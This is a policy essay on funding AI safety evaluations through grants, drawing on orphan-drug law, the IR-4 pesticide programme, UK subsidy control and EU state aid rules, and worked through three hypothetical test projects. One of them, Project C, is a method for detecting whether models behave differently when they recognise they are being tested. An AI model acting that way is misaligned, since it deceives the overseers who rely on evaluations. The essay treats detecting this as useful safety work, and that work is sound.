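On 23 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave orphan status to remdesivir, an antiviral drug made by Gilead Sciences, as a treatment for Covid-19. The United States had reported around 40,000 cases, far below the 200,000 limit for orphan status. But cases were doubling roughly every three days, and at that rate they would pass 200,000 in about a week. They did so in early April. Gilead had already asked the FDA to withdraw the status amid public criticism, two days after receiving it. Remdesivir brought in about $2.8 billion worldwide that year.

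The count was correct that day but useless for estimating sales. Officials could see this from the recent trend, without an accurate epidemic model.

The sales route is open to the same mistake. In 1994, the FDA gave orphan status to buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, after accepting that its maker couldn't expect to recover the cost. Products containing buprenorphine later sold for more than $1 billion a year. The FDA revoked the status in 2019 after a competitor petitioned against it.

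AI testing could grow quickly too, particularly if a government makes some tests compulsory. A funder should therefore estimate sales for the whole time the test will be on the market, and say which new laws or customers the estimate assumes. It can also reconsider a multi-year grant halfway through, or ask for some of the money back if sales are much higher than forecast.

### Public money for missing safety data

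Exclusive rights cost the government little, but they help only a firm that expects to sell something. Two American programmes pay for the data directly.

The first is the IR-4 Project, which has supported growers of fruit, vegetables and other "specialty crops" since 1963. It runs field trials and laboratory studies and submits the results to EPA so that farmers can legally use a pesticide on a minor crop. *Minor Crop Pest Management Program Interregional Research Project #4 (IR-4)*, from NIFA, the research funding agency of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), describes it as a non-competitive grant, currently held by North Carolina State University. Proposed studies compete with one another within the programme.

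Its selection process is unusually open. According to the IR-4 Project's *Facilitating Registration of Pest Management Technology for Specialty Crops and Specialty Uses* (2024), anyone may request a study except representatives of pesticide companies. Slides from the IR-4 Project (2024) show the steps that follow:

1. The registrant reviews the request, since the study would be wasted if the firm wouldn't sell the product for that crop.
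2. Requests that are researchable go forward to an online nomination round in late summer.
3. Growers, scientists and officials rank the nominations at a workshop in September.
4. A national planning meeting assigns the chosen studies to researchers.

Michigan State University's *2025 IR-4 Food Use Workshop prioritizes new solutions for specialty crop growers* reports that participants chose 35 of 248 top-priority nominations, about one in seven, for full residue studies. They also chose 13 smaller studies of whether a product works and is safe for the crop. They considered the available alternatives, the damage the pest could do, and whether farmers were already relying on emergency permissions. A full residue study normally takes up to 30 months.

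Congress provides $15 million a year, according to USDA budget notes for 2024 through 2026. The 2027 request keeps that amount, even though it would cut NIFA's discretionary funding from about $1.69 billion to $1.03 billion. USDA's own scientists bring another $3.1 million to joint work. Growers and the pesticide industry give about $1.25 million in cash, and the project values in-kind contributions, such as land, test products and waived fees, at about $15 million.

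Between 2020 and 2023, the project helped secure an average of 282 new tolerances and 894 new registrations on food crops a year. A tolerance is the legal maximum for a pesticide's residue on a food. Results can vary a lot. NIMSS's *SAES-422 Multistate Research Activity Accomplishments Report* lists 346 residue trials but only 3 new tolerances, though these figures don't describe the same studies because EPA decides on tolerances long after the trials begin.

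The IR-4 Project also cites an estimate by economists at Michigan State University that its work adds $8.97 billion a year to the American economy. This includes the project's own spending and the effects of people spending that money again. The project credits one small funding source with a proportional share of the total, which gives a return of $530 per dollar. That average reflects six decades of accumulated work and doesn't show what another dollar would achieve.

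These markets may also not be too small. Specialty crops are worth nearly $60 billion a year at the farm, so a levy of about 3 cents on every $100 of sales would replace all the public funding. A single radish study may never pay for itself, but the growers as a group could afford the programme. They struggle partly because they have to co-ordinate, and the market limitation test doesn't measure that.

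Congress has also authorised a fund that could recover some of its costs. Under the U.S. Code, the Minor Use Pesticide Data Revolving Fund may receive up to $10 million a year, plus the fees USDA collects for data produced with its grants. Authorisation permits later spending but doesn't supply the money.

The second programme deals with medicines for children. Companies test many drugs only on adults, so doctors have to guess the right dose for a child. While a drug is still on patent, the US government can offer its maker six more months of protection from competitors in return for studying it in children. This incentive doesn't work once the patent has expired and several firms sell the same drug, because none of them could keep the benefit of a study to itself.

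The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 therefore lets the National Institutes of Health (NIH) pay for the studies. NIH consults experts and publishes a list of priorities. The FDA can then send a written request for a study to the companies that hold approvals for the drug. If none of them agrees within 30 days, NIH can invite researchers to bid for the work. Congress has authorised $25 million a year for the programme in recent periods.

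One of the trials compared two old drugs for stopping prolonged seizures, lorazepam and diazepam. Many doctors preferred lorazepam, although the FDA hadn't approved it for this use in children. *Lorazepam vs Diazepam for Pediatric Status Epilepticus* (Chamberlain et al., 2014) reports the results for 273 children treated at 11 hospitals. Lorazepam succeeded in 72.9% of cases and diazepam in 72.1%, so lorazepam had no real advantage. That result is useful to hospitals, but the trial would have been a poor investment for a company hoping to sell more lorazepam.

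### Whether better incentives increased research

Companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to the American market in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act and have brought hundreds since. The Act may have contributed to this increase, but genetics and drug discovery also improved, and the price of new medicines rose.

The economist Wesley Yin tried to separate the effect of the law from these trends in *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008). He compared new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases with those for more common diseases, before and after the law. New trials rose substantially and stayed higher for the more common of the rare diseases, but there was only a one-off increase for the rarest. In *R&D and Market Size*, Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile (2021) similarly found that the incentives in American and European laws have the most effect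 on the more common orphan diseases.

If a tax credit repays half the cost of a £10 million trial, a drug with expected net sales of £6 million becomes profitable, but one with expected net sales of £3 million still loses £2 million. Exclusive rights have the same weakness, since they are worth little without sales to protect. Neither would make an AI test with no paying customers profitable.

In *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), Yin found that companies also developed drugs for subdivisions of common diseases that were narrow enough to count as rare. Some of these drugs may suit their patients better. But when eligibility depends on a market-size threshold, applicants can divide a market until each part looks small enough to qualify. A testing company, for example, could apply separately for tests in finance, health and law when one product would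 serve all three.

### The British market for AI assurance

AI assurance means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the results to the people who rely on them. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted about 524 firms that supplied it in the UK, including 84 specialists. All these firms together employed more than 12,000 people and generated an estimated £1.01 billion. That is about £1.9 million per firm, slightly less than the cost of Project A or Project B.

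These figures show that customers pay for checks on AI, but they are much weaker evidence of demand for AI safety evaluations. Assurance also includes work such as checking a recruitment tool for bias or confirming that a product complies with data protection law. A bank might buy both services but have no interest in testing whether a model could help someone attack a power station. Most of the 524 firms also have other lines of business.

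The government thought the market could grow by about 18% a year, to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. It also found that customers' limited understanding of AI risks and of what assurance could do for them was holding back demand. An applicant could cite the forecast to argue that its market will soon be large, or the current obstacles to argue that it is too small. Neither shows whether a particular test will sell. Letters from prospective clients or prices paid for similar tests would be better evidence.

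Grants to British assurance firms can't be based on the market's total size, because a £1 billion market can contain products that will never repay their cost.

### Sales that the researchers give up

Project A, the published test suite for open-weight models, costs £2m and has no expected sales, so it passes the market limitation test. Project B fails because its expected sales of £3m exceed its £2m cost. Project C, the published method for detecting whether models behave differently when tested, costs £1m and has no expected sales, so it also passes.

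The results for A and C look alike only because their researchers plan to give the work away. Any project can pass by setting its price at zero. A funder should therefore also ask how much the work could earn if the researchers sold it:

| Project | Cost | Planned sales | Most that firms would pay | Market limitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £2m | None | £1.2m | Yes, published or sold |
| B | £2m | £3m | At least £3m | No |
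| C | £1m | None | £1.5m | Only if published |

A would lose money either way, but C might not. If C's researchers kept the method secret and licensed it to the three developers for £400,000 each, they would collect £1.2m and make a £200,000 profit. Each developer would be £100,000 better off. The test on its own would therefore admit a project that firms could fund together, much as growers might be able to fund IR-4.

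C may still be worth publishing, since much of its £2.5m benefit to the public could depend on outside researchers being able to check and use the method. But the developers might have paid for the method itself, so a funder that pays for C is paying for publication and can ask the developers to contribute.

Whether B passes depends on when the sales arrive and what discount rate is used. Suppose the provider spends £2m at the start and receives £1m at the end of each of the next three years. At a discount rate of 7%, the sales are worth £2.62m today, and B comfortably fails the test. An investor who wanted a return of 25% a year would value them at only £1.95m and turn the project down. An applicant could therefore make B pass by choosing a high rate, so the funder should set one rate for everyone. If investors do demand 25% from a sound testing company, the problem may lie in the supply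 of finance, and a loan could solve it.

### Tests that nobody needs in order to sell

The comparison with medicines and pesticides has a serious weakness. A company can't sell a new drug or pesticide without the required safety data, but most AI developers can release a model without any safety evaluation. The EU's AI Act is an exception, since it requires testing of the most capable general-purpose models. Duties on registered AI firms could change this, but registration alone doesn't require a firm to buy a test.

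This makes it unclear whose sales the funder should count. EPA counts the registrant's sales of the pesticide, because the safety studies make those sales possible. If an AI funder counted developers' sales of their models, which reach tens of billions of dollars a year at the largest companies, hardly any test would qualify. If it counted the tester's sales of the test, most published research would qualify automatically. The tester's sales are the right figure where testing is voluntary, because the developer's revenue doesn't depend on the test. Where the law requires a particular test before release, the developer's sales become relevant, and the case for a grant is much weaker.

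Exclusive rights, the usual reward, wouldn't work for AI safety tests either. Bayer valued exclusive use of its data because competitors needed such data to enter the market. An AI developer with exclusive rights to a safety test would gain much less, since its rivals could release their models without one. Exclusivity might even do harm by preventing other developers from using a good test.

Off-patent medicines for children are a closer match. The drugs are already on sale, their makers don't need the missing studies to keep selling them, and no single maker could keep the benefit to itself. The same is true of many tests of AI models already in use. A funder could copy NIH's procedure by publishing a specification for the test and giving developers 30 days to offer to pay for it. The risk is that a developer who expects the government to pay will say nothing for 30 days.

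## Additionality and the size of the grant

When a developer says nothing about a test, officials can't easily tell whether it has no use for the test or is waiting for someone else to pay for it. The difference matters because a grant funds something new only if nobody else would have paid.

The counterfactual is what would most probably happen without the grant. Additionality is the part of the outcome that happens only because of the grant, and deadweight is the part that would have happened anyway. Suppose a fund pays for ten tests, and the testers would have built four of them with other money. Then six tests are additional and four are deadweight. The four may well be the best of the ten, since good projects find other backers more easily than bad ones. A panel that ranks applications only on quality can therefore fund a lot of deadweight.

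### Four ways a grant can change a project

A grant can be partly additional even if the project would have gone ahead without it. The UK government's *Subsidy control principles assessment guide* (2024) lists four changes that officials can count:

- The project happens when it otherwise wouldn't.
- The project is larger. A test suite might cover fifty open-weight models instead of five.
- The project is better. Researchers might check their tasks against human experts, or publish a method they would have kept secret.
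- The project comes significantly sooner.

Delays matter more in evaluation research than in most fields because tests become obsolete quickly. Suppose Project A's test suite would be useful for the next 18 months, until models outgrow it. Without the grant, its makers could have raised the money elsewhere but would have published six months later. The grant then adds a third of the suite's useful life, or about £2m of its £6m benefit. If the suite stayed useful for 20 years, publishing six months earlier would add little.

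### When a grant is a subsidy

In Britain, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 makes additionality a legal requirement, but only for grants that are subsidies. The Department for Business and Trade's *Subsidy Control rules* give officials four questions, and a grant is a subsidy only if the answer to all of them is yes:

1. Does a public authority provide the money, directly or indirectly, from public resources?
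2. Does the money give one or more enterprises an advantage they couldn't have got on market terms?
3. Does it go to some enterprises and not others?
4. Could it have a genuine effect on competition or investment within the UK, or on international trade or investment?

An enterprise is anybody that offers goods or services on a market. A charity is therefore an enterprise when it sells audits, and Project B's provider is one too. A university that builds Project A and gives it away probably isn't acting as an enterprise, so its grant may fall outside the Act. If it does, additionality still matters to the business case, but no competitor could go to court over it.

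Some subsidies are exempt from most of the rules. An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 over three financial years without any assessment against the Act's principles. Authorities have to add small awards together, so splitting Project C's £500,000 into two payments wouldn't bring it under the limit. There is also an exemption for safeguarding national security. For research, development and innovation, the government has already assessed one route, so officials need only check that an award meets its conditions.

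Every other subsidy has to satisfy seven principles, which the guide groups into four steps.

| Step | Principles | What the authority must conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective and choice of tool | A and E | The subsidy pursues a specific objective that remedies a market failure or unfairness, and no less distortive tool would achieve it |
| 2. Incentives | C and D | The subsidy changes what the recipient does, and doesn't normally pay for costs the recipient would have met anyway |
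| 3. Size and side effects | B and F | The subsidy is no bigger than necessary, and its design minimises harm to competition and investment in the UK |
| 4. Balance | G | The benefits outweigh the harms, including harm to international trade and investment |

In Step 2, the additionality test, officials describe what would happen without the subsidy in the short and long run, and show how the subsidy changes the recipient's behaviour. Principle D makes ordinary running costs, such as rent and existing staff, hard to justify. This is awkward for a testing group that mostly wants to keep its team together between projects, although an authority can make an exception if it gives reasons.

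The authority that wants to award a grant also assesses it. The Subsidy Advice Unit, part of the UK's competition regulator, reviews the largest subsidies. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK subsidy control regime* records that the main threshold for this review rose from £10m to £25m in August 2025. Hardly any grant for evaluation research will come near that amount, so the remaining check on the authority is the risk that a rival sues and it has to recover the money.

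### The European rules

EU law prohibits state aid, with some exceptions. The European Commission's 2022 framework for research aid sets out one group of these exceptions. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2022), which oversees state aid in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, adopted the same text.

As in Britain, the additionality test doesn't apply to much published research. When a research organisation does independent research and publishes it freely and non-exclusively, the Commission generally regards both activities as non-economic. A university that built Project A, the published suite, and also ran Project B, the paid service, would have to keep separate accounts so that public money for the suite didn't subsidise the service. Funding from the EU's own institutions, for example through the Horizon Europe research programme, isn't state aid. When a ministry buys research through a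 properly run open tender, the payment is generally a purchase rather than aid.

Aid can also reach a firm indirectly. If a university and three developers did Project C together and the developers got exclusive rights cheaply, the public contribution could count as aid to the developers. The partners avoid this if they publish the results widely and the university keeps any intellectual property from its own work.

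If the grant is aid, it must have an incentive effect, meaning that the firm does something it wouldn't have done without the money, or does it on a different scale or in a different way. The first, crude check is whether the firm started work before it applied. If it did, the project is ineligible. Starting work includes signing the first contract for the project, but not doing a feasibility study. This check misses firms that apply before starting but would have done the same work without the grant.

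For large individual awards that need the Commission's approval, a government must also describe the counterfactual, which is what the firm would do without the aid. It can describe a specific alternative that the firm considered, or show that the firm had no alternative project. The Commission suggests using board papers, internal business plans, risk assessments and documents prepared for lenders, and may compare the firm's figures with those of its industry. It also looks at whether the project would be profitable, how late and uncertain the receipts are, and how much of its investment the firm would lose if the project failed.

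The same comparison gives a measure of how much money a project needs. The framework defines "net extra costs" as the difference in expected net present value between the project and a viable alternative that the firm would otherwise have chosen. Net present value (NPV) is the value today of all future receipts minus all costs, so

$$\text{funding gap}=NPV_{\text{alternative}}-NPV_{\text{project}}$$

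where both values exclude the aid. If the firm has no alternative project, the first term is zero and the gap is just the project's own expected loss. Project A, with no sales and a £2m cost, has a gap of £2m. Project B has none, since at a 7% discount rate its sales are worth £0.62m more than its cost.

But if B's provider could instead build a product with an NPV of £0.8m, there would be a gap of £0.18m, even though B makes money. This gap is the cost of persuading the provider to choose B, and it is less than a fifth of the £1m grant the provider is asking for.

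Under the framework, the Commission treats the need for national aid as established if the EU is also financing the project. This shortcut is hard to defend, because an EU grant may be evidence that experts liked the project, but not that it needs a second grant.

### Caps for three kinds of research

Even a firm with a funding gap isn't entitled to full funding. The Commission caps aid intensity, the share of eligible costs that public money may cover, and the cap is lower for work closer to the market and for larger firms. Projects closer to the market tend to have more earning potential, and grants to them could distort competition more, while smaller firms generally find it harder to raise money.

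These are the limits in the annexes to the European Commission's *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2022). The figures in brackets apply if the firm publishes its results widely or collaborates in a way that meets the Commission's conditions.

| Type of research | Small firm | Medium-sized firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | 100% | 100% | 100% |
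| Industrial research | 70% (80%) | 60% (75%) | 50% (65%) |
| Experimental development | 45% (60%) | 35% (50%) | 25% (40%) |

Fundamental research seeks new knowledge about the foundations of a phenomenon, with no direct commercial use in view. Industrial research seeks new knowledge or skills for making or greatly improving products and services. Experimental development mostly combines existing knowledge to make something new or better, and includes prototypes and trials in realistic conditions.

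Evaluation research can fall into any of these categories. A study of why models behave differently when they recognise a test could be fundamental research. Turning the findings into a detection method that developers can use, which is closer to the work promised in Project C, looks like industrial research. Building a simulated company network from known software and attack techniques is probably experimental development, no matter how hard the network is to hack.

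Running an existing test for a client isn't research. The definition of experimental development mentions "testing", but this refers to trials of the product under development. The definition also excludes routine or periodic changes to existing products. Replacing worn-out tasks in a published suite could count as routine, although it may be the work that most needs public money.

If a small firm carried out Project A as industrial research and published the results, public money could cover 80% of the cost, or £1.6m. If the work were classed as experimental development, the limit would be £1.2m. The firm has no sales and would have to find the remaining £0.4m or £0.8m elsewhere. The suite is worth a combined £1.2m to firms, so in principle they could pay the difference, but each would prefer the others to do so. A cap meant to prevent waste could therefore stop a project that has very little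 deadweight. A university doing the same work outside the state aid rules could receive the full £2m.

Project B's provider might try to use the separate category for testing and experimentation infrastructure, which covers shared facilities that several users can book on market terms. The basic limit for a small firm is 45%, so the £1m the provider wants is £100,000 over the limit. The provider would also have to show that its service didn't duplicate existing ones. Project C's £0.5m is half the project's cost, a share that even a large firm could receive for industrial research.

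### The new block exemption

Most European grants do not go to the European Commission for approval, because the General Block Exemption Regulation exempts aid that meets standard conditions. According to the Commission's *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*, governments reported aid under 6,509 exempted measures in 2024. These made up 69% of all active measures, up from 41% in 2014. The current version of the regulation expires on 31 December 2026 (EUR-Lex).

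The Commission published a draft replacement in February 2026 and planned to adopt it by the end of the year, to take effect on 1 January 2027. It had apparently not adopted it by late November. On 28 October, a position paper from the Guild, a group of research universities, *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026), was still responding to a draft. On 27 November, Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) described the new regulation as "expected to enter into force in early 2027". The final text could differ from the draft.

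The draft would make research grants simpler to give. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, by the state aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides, describes a new category of "applied research" that would let governments fund projects without separating industrial research from experimental development. That would spare officials a difficult decision about Project A. The draft also allows higher aid intensities for small amounts of aid, and Hogan Lovells' *EU State aid* notes that the simpler conditions would extend beyond small and medium-sized firms. Some innovative start-ups could receive research aid despite losses that technically make them "undertakings in difficulty", which the current rules exclude. This could help young testing companies that spend their capital before they have customers.

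The basic additionality check would stay. A firm would still have to apply before starting work, and a one-off grant to a large firm would have to increase the project's scope, its speed or the private money going into it. However, the draft no longer requires a programme review of aid schemes with annual budgets above €150m, so governments would have less reason to find out how much of their spending went to work that firms would have done anyway.

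### Ranking the three projects

None of these rules produces a ranking, which a funder with limited money needs. A simple way to get one is to multiply a project's total worth by the chance that it would not go ahead unaided, and divide by the grant:

$$\text{additional value per public pound}=\frac{(1-p)V}{G}$$

Here $V$ is the project's worth to everyone, $p$ is the chance that it goes ahead without the grant, and $G$ is the size of the grant. The formula assumes that the project is certain to go ahead if it gets the grant. It gives a gross value, before subtracting the project's cost.

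| Project | Total worth | Chance of going ahead unaided | Additional worth | Grant | Additional worth per public pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6m | 10% | £5.4m | £2m | 2.7 |
| B | £3.5m | 90% | £0.35m | £1m | 0.35 |
| C | £4m | 50% | £2m | £0.5m | 4.0 |

A has the largest additional worth, but C ranks first because its grant is so small. If the developers refused to pay their half and the public had to fund the full £1m, C would score 2.0 and fall behind A.

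The probabilities are guesses, and nobody will ever observe them, since each project either gets its grant or doesn't. A careful official might put A's chance anywhere from zero to 40%, B's from 70% to 95%, and C's from 30% to 80%. The scores would then run as follows:

| Project | Most favourable guess | Least favourable guess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| C | 5.6 | 1.6 |

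B ranks last throughout, so the official can reject its application with some confidence despite knowing very little. The order of A and C is much less certain. If A has a 10% chance of going ahead unaided, it overtakes C once C's chance passes about 66%. An official who raised the estimate for C from even odds to two in three after one conversation with a developer would reverse the decision.

Errors in estimating a project's chance of going ahead without the grant also matter more when that chance is high. Raising the estimate for project A from 10% to 15% lowers its score by about 6%, but raising the estimate for project B from 90% to 95% halves its score.

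The British guide tells officials to select the single most realistic counterfactual instead of using probabilities. For A, that is no project, so the whole £6m is additional and the score is 3.0. For B, the project goes ahead without the grant, so the score is zero. This method is simple but fails for C, where the score is either 8.0 or zero depending on whether the official puts the chance of the project going ahead without the grant below or above 50%. It would be better to report both scenarios and say what evidence would favour each.

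C also shows why asking only whether a project would go ahead without the grant can be too blunt. If the developers paid for the method themselves, they might keep it secret. Suppose secrecy would reduce the public benefit from £2.5m to £1m. The grant would then add £1.5m by making the method public, even if the project was going ahead anyway. Averaging that with the £4m it adds in the other scenario gives £2.75m, or 5.5 per public pound. C's deadweight is therefore smaller than it looks, provided the grant agreement requires publication.

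A smaller grant might achieve the same thing. If one developer refused to join, the other two would only break even without public money. With a £100,000 grant, each would pay £450,000 and gain £50,000, so the project could go ahead without the third. A £500,000 grant would raise each developer's gain to £250,000 but cost the funder five times as much. Principle B favours the smallest sum that works, and a funder can start low and raise its offer if the developers don't agree. However, the developers might then spend six months negotiating over a method that will soon be out of date.

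### What studies of research grants have found

Economists have spent decades studying crowding out, in which public money replaces private spending. If a firm receives £1m and cuts its own research budget by £1m, the grant has added no research.

In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of research on whether public R&D money replaces private spending. Of 33 studies, 11 found that on balance it did. This crowding out was more common in studies of individual firms and business units (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries or countries (2 of 14). David, Hall and Toole were not satisfied with the evidence, mainly because governments don't give grants at random. Firms with promising projects win more grants and would have spent more on research anyway, so simply comparing winners with other firms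 makes grants look more effective than they are.

In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (2000), Scott Wallsten tried to separate the effect of winning a grant from the quality of the firm. He studied the Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which American federal agencies reserve part of their research budgets for small firms. He used differences in how much money the agencies had available for each firm's kind of research, because more money raises a firm's chance of winning but shouldn't otherwise change its plans. He found that the grants crowded out firms' own research spending dollar for dollar, though he recognised that some firms might have used the money to keep up research they would otherwise have cut.

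Sabrina Howell got a much more favourable result from the same programme in *Financing Innovation* (2017). The Department of Energy ranks the applicants in each competition and funds them from the top down as far as its budget allows. A firm just above the cutoff should be much like a firm just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. Howell found that an early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue. Later-stage grants of about $1m had far less effect.

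The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile. Wallsten measured research spending at firms that published their accounts, and such firms generally had other ways to raise money. Howell mostly studied young private companies and measured what became of them. She found the strongest effects among firms short of finance and concluded that the money helped because it let them build prototypes. A small testing company with an idea but no working product resembles Howell's firms, while an established consultancy adding an AI practice does not.

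In *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (2014), Raffaello Bronzini and Eleonora Iachini found a similar divide in northern Italy, again by comparing firms on either side of the cutoff for an award. Small firms increased their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms showed no increase.

*The Effectiveness of R&D Subsidies* (2016), by Christos Dimos and Geoff Pugh, is the broadest summary, combining 52 studies published since 2000. After allowing for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality. Grants can still increase total research under this finding, because economists in this field often reserve "additionality" for cases where a grant leads a firm to spend more of its own money as well. A firm that spends a £1m grant on research and leaves its own budget unchanged has still done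 £1m of research that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

More recent studies mostly use award lines like Howell's, and several have found larger benefits. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (2022), by Pietro Santoleri and colleagues, found that winners in an EU programme for small firms invested more, produced more citation-weighted patents, attracted more outside equity and were less likely to fail. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Howell and other colleagues, compared two kinds of US Air Force competition. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, and winning had no measurable effect on the firms. In open competitions, firms proposed their own ideas, and winners were more likely to get venture capital and later military contracts. This is a mild warning to funders that plan to invite bids on a detailed specification for an AI test.

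Looking only at recipients can also miss most of the benefit. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (2022), Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan used the fact that some American states top up federal research grants and others don't. They estimated that for every patent a recipient produced, other firms and inventors produced three more. Projects A and C are meant to have this kind of effect, but patents would measure it poorly because researchers rarely patent a published test.

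A grant to a university may also fund work that would have happened anyway. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the US National Institutes of Health, typically worth about $1.7m. A grant led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They explain that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. In AI safety, several charities and government funds may receive the same proposal, so a funder could easily pay for something that another was about to support.

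A grant can also be additional for one project but not for the field. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that American government research spending raised scientists' pay, and that ignoring this could make estimates of the spending's effect 30% to 50% too high. If Project A hires six expert task writers away from another safety team, the official should subtract what they would have produced there.

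None of these studies covers grants for evaluation research, but they offer a rough guide to the probability that a project would go ahead without a grant. They suggest a lower probability for small firms that can't raise money, and a higher one for large firms and for well-known academic groups with several possible funders.

### A developer with billions in revenue

Suppose a developer with revenue of £10bn a year asks for the £0.5m grant for Project C. It earns that much every 26 minutes, so lack of money can't be holding it back. But the method costs £1m and is worth no more than £0.5m to the developer, however rich it is. The developer's wealth therefore rules out arguments about access to finance but doesn't affect the public goods argument.

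The more serious difficulty is that a rich developer can be expensive to persuade. If the researchers who would work on C could instead work on a product with an NPV of £5m, the funding gap is £5.5m, which is the £5m forgone plus the £0.5m loss on the method. A university might do the same work for £1m. If the developer accepts £0.5m despite having such a profitable alternative, it probably had other reasons to do the project, such as its reputation or a regulator's expectations, and might have done it without a grant.

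For these reasons, a grant to outside researchers will usually be better than a grant to the developer, unless the work needs something that only the developer has. Principle E also requires a British authority to consider tools other than subsidies, such as making the test compulsory. A grant to one developer could also give it an advantage over its rivals, though publishing the method openly would reduce that advantage.

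The case is stronger for paying a developer to do something extra with work it has already done. Suppose a developer has spent £2m on a test for its own models and sees no reason to release the test. Removing confidential material, writing instructions and checking that the test runs on other companies' models might cost £300,000. The public could pay for the £300,000 alone, since the developer chose to spend the £2m. The developer would still have to show that it wasn't about to publish the test anyway.

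### Applicants who say they need the money

An applicant knows much more about its own plans than the funder does and has a strong incentive to say that the project depends on the grant, so a signed statement saying so is weak evidence. The internal documents that the Commission asks for are better evidence, especially if the firm wrote them before it heard about the scheme. But a large firm with good advisers can leave a project out of next year's budget until the grant decision arrives, and the budget will then correctly show that the project has no other funding. A start-up with four staff may need the grant but have no board papers to submit as evidence.

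Asking applicants to compete on price can reduce additionality. Suppose a fund supports whoever requests the smallest share of the cost. Project B's provider expects a £1m profit without any help, so it can ask for 5% and win. Project A's makers can't ask for less than 40%, even if every firm that benefits pays in full. The fund would spend very little, but achieve almost nothing that wouldn't have happened anyway. Requiring applicants to match the grant with private money favours the same sort of project.

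Repayment works better for projects that expect sales. The European framework describes a repayable advance, a loan whose repayment depends on how the project turns out. If B's provider received £1m and had to repay it once sales passed £2m, its expected £3m of sales would trigger full repayment. A provider confident of success would gain little by exaggerating its need. Repayment doesn't help with A or the published version of C, because neither has sales to repay from.

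Funders can also collect evidence that applicants don't control. A funder could check a year later how many of the projects that narrowly missed an award went ahead anyway. If 9 of 20 did, the funder could start the next round by assuming that 45% of winners would go ahead without a grant, which would be more defensible than relying on anything the applicants wrote. The near-misses may be slightly weaker than the winners, so the true figure for winners could be higher. To remove that bias, a funder can draw lots among applications of similar quality, as the British Academy began doing for its small research grants in 2022, and compare what happens to the funded and unfunded projects.

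## The business case for public money

The funder needs its own business case for a project, covering need, value, affordability and delivery, as well as evidence that the project is additional, meaning it wouldn't go ahead without the grant. Additionality alone doesn't justify public money, because a bad idea that nobody else will fund is also fully additional.

A business case is different from an exploitation plan, in which applicants describe how they will earn money from the results or put them to use. The two are easy to confuse because "business case" sounds like a plan for making a profit.

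| | Business case | Exploitation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The funder's officials | The applicant |
| Benefits that count | Everyone's | Mainly the applicant's and its users' |
| Project A, the published test suite | Strong: £6m of benefit for £2m | No sales |
| Project B, the testing service | Weak: clients will probably pay for it anyway | Strong: £3m of sales for £2m |

A public fund that scores applications on commercial potential can end up rejecting work because nobody can sell it, even though the lack of a market is often the best reason for public funding. Suppose a fund marks applications on ten questions worth 10 points each, with a pass mark of 70, and two of the questions are about market size and expected revenue. Applicants whose project has no market would score zero on those two if they answered honestly, so they would need an average of 8.75 on the other eight to pass.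 Applicants who got full marks on both would need an average of only 6.25.

Funders should still ask for an exploitation plan, because a test suite is useful only if someone runs it. But the plan needn't involve sales. The regulation that set up Horizon Europe defines exploitation to include further research and work on technical standards. Under a similar definition, Project A's makers could explain who will run the tests, who will act on the results, and who will replace tasks once models have learned them.

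### Five cases for one test suite

British officials write business cases using the Five Case Model, which the UK government summarises in the *Green Book*. The cases are five views of a single proposal, and officials should develop them together.

| Case | What officials have to show | Project A |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Why the government should act, and how the proposal would help | Nobody will pay for public tests of downloadable models |
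| Economic | Which option is the best value for society | £6m of benefit for £2m, compared with other ways to get the tests |
| Commercial | Who will supply the work and who bears which risks | A university or testing company, paid as it delivers |
| Financial | Whether the public bodies involved can afford it | £2m from a research budget, with no income to offset it |
| Management | Whether the team can deliver, and how anyone will know | Named staff, deadlines and a date for a programme review |

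The strategic case includes a theory of change, which explains how the money would lead to the intended result. Project A uses money and experts' time to build a test suite, in the hope that downloadable models will harm fewer people. That requires somebody to run the tests, notice a dangerous result and act on it. An application that describes only the suite omits these later steps, which make up most of the theory.

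Objectives must be specific and time-limited, and should preferably describe results rather than products. "Publish 200 tasks by December" describes a product. "Two independent groups publish results for each of the 20 most downloaded models within a month of its release" is closer to what the government wants, and allows cheaper ways of achieving it.

Officials count the same £2m differently in the economic and financial cases. In the economic case, they remove inflation, discount future amounts at 3.5% a year and include effects on everyone in the country. In the financial case, they list the cash that public bodies will pay and receive, with inflation and without discounting. A project that is excellent value in the economic case can therefore still be unaffordable this year.

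Officials must also correct for optimism by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. If Project A cost 25% more than planned and its benefits were 40% lower, it would still deliver £3.6m of benefits for £2.5m.

The number of years over which benefits are counted matters more. The standard period is ten years for proposals other than infrastructure, buildings and a few special cases, but the period should match the proposal's real lifetime. If Project A's £6m of benefit comes from 18 months of use, as in the earlier example, an official who assumed ten years of use at the same rate would count £40m.

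### Projects inside a programme

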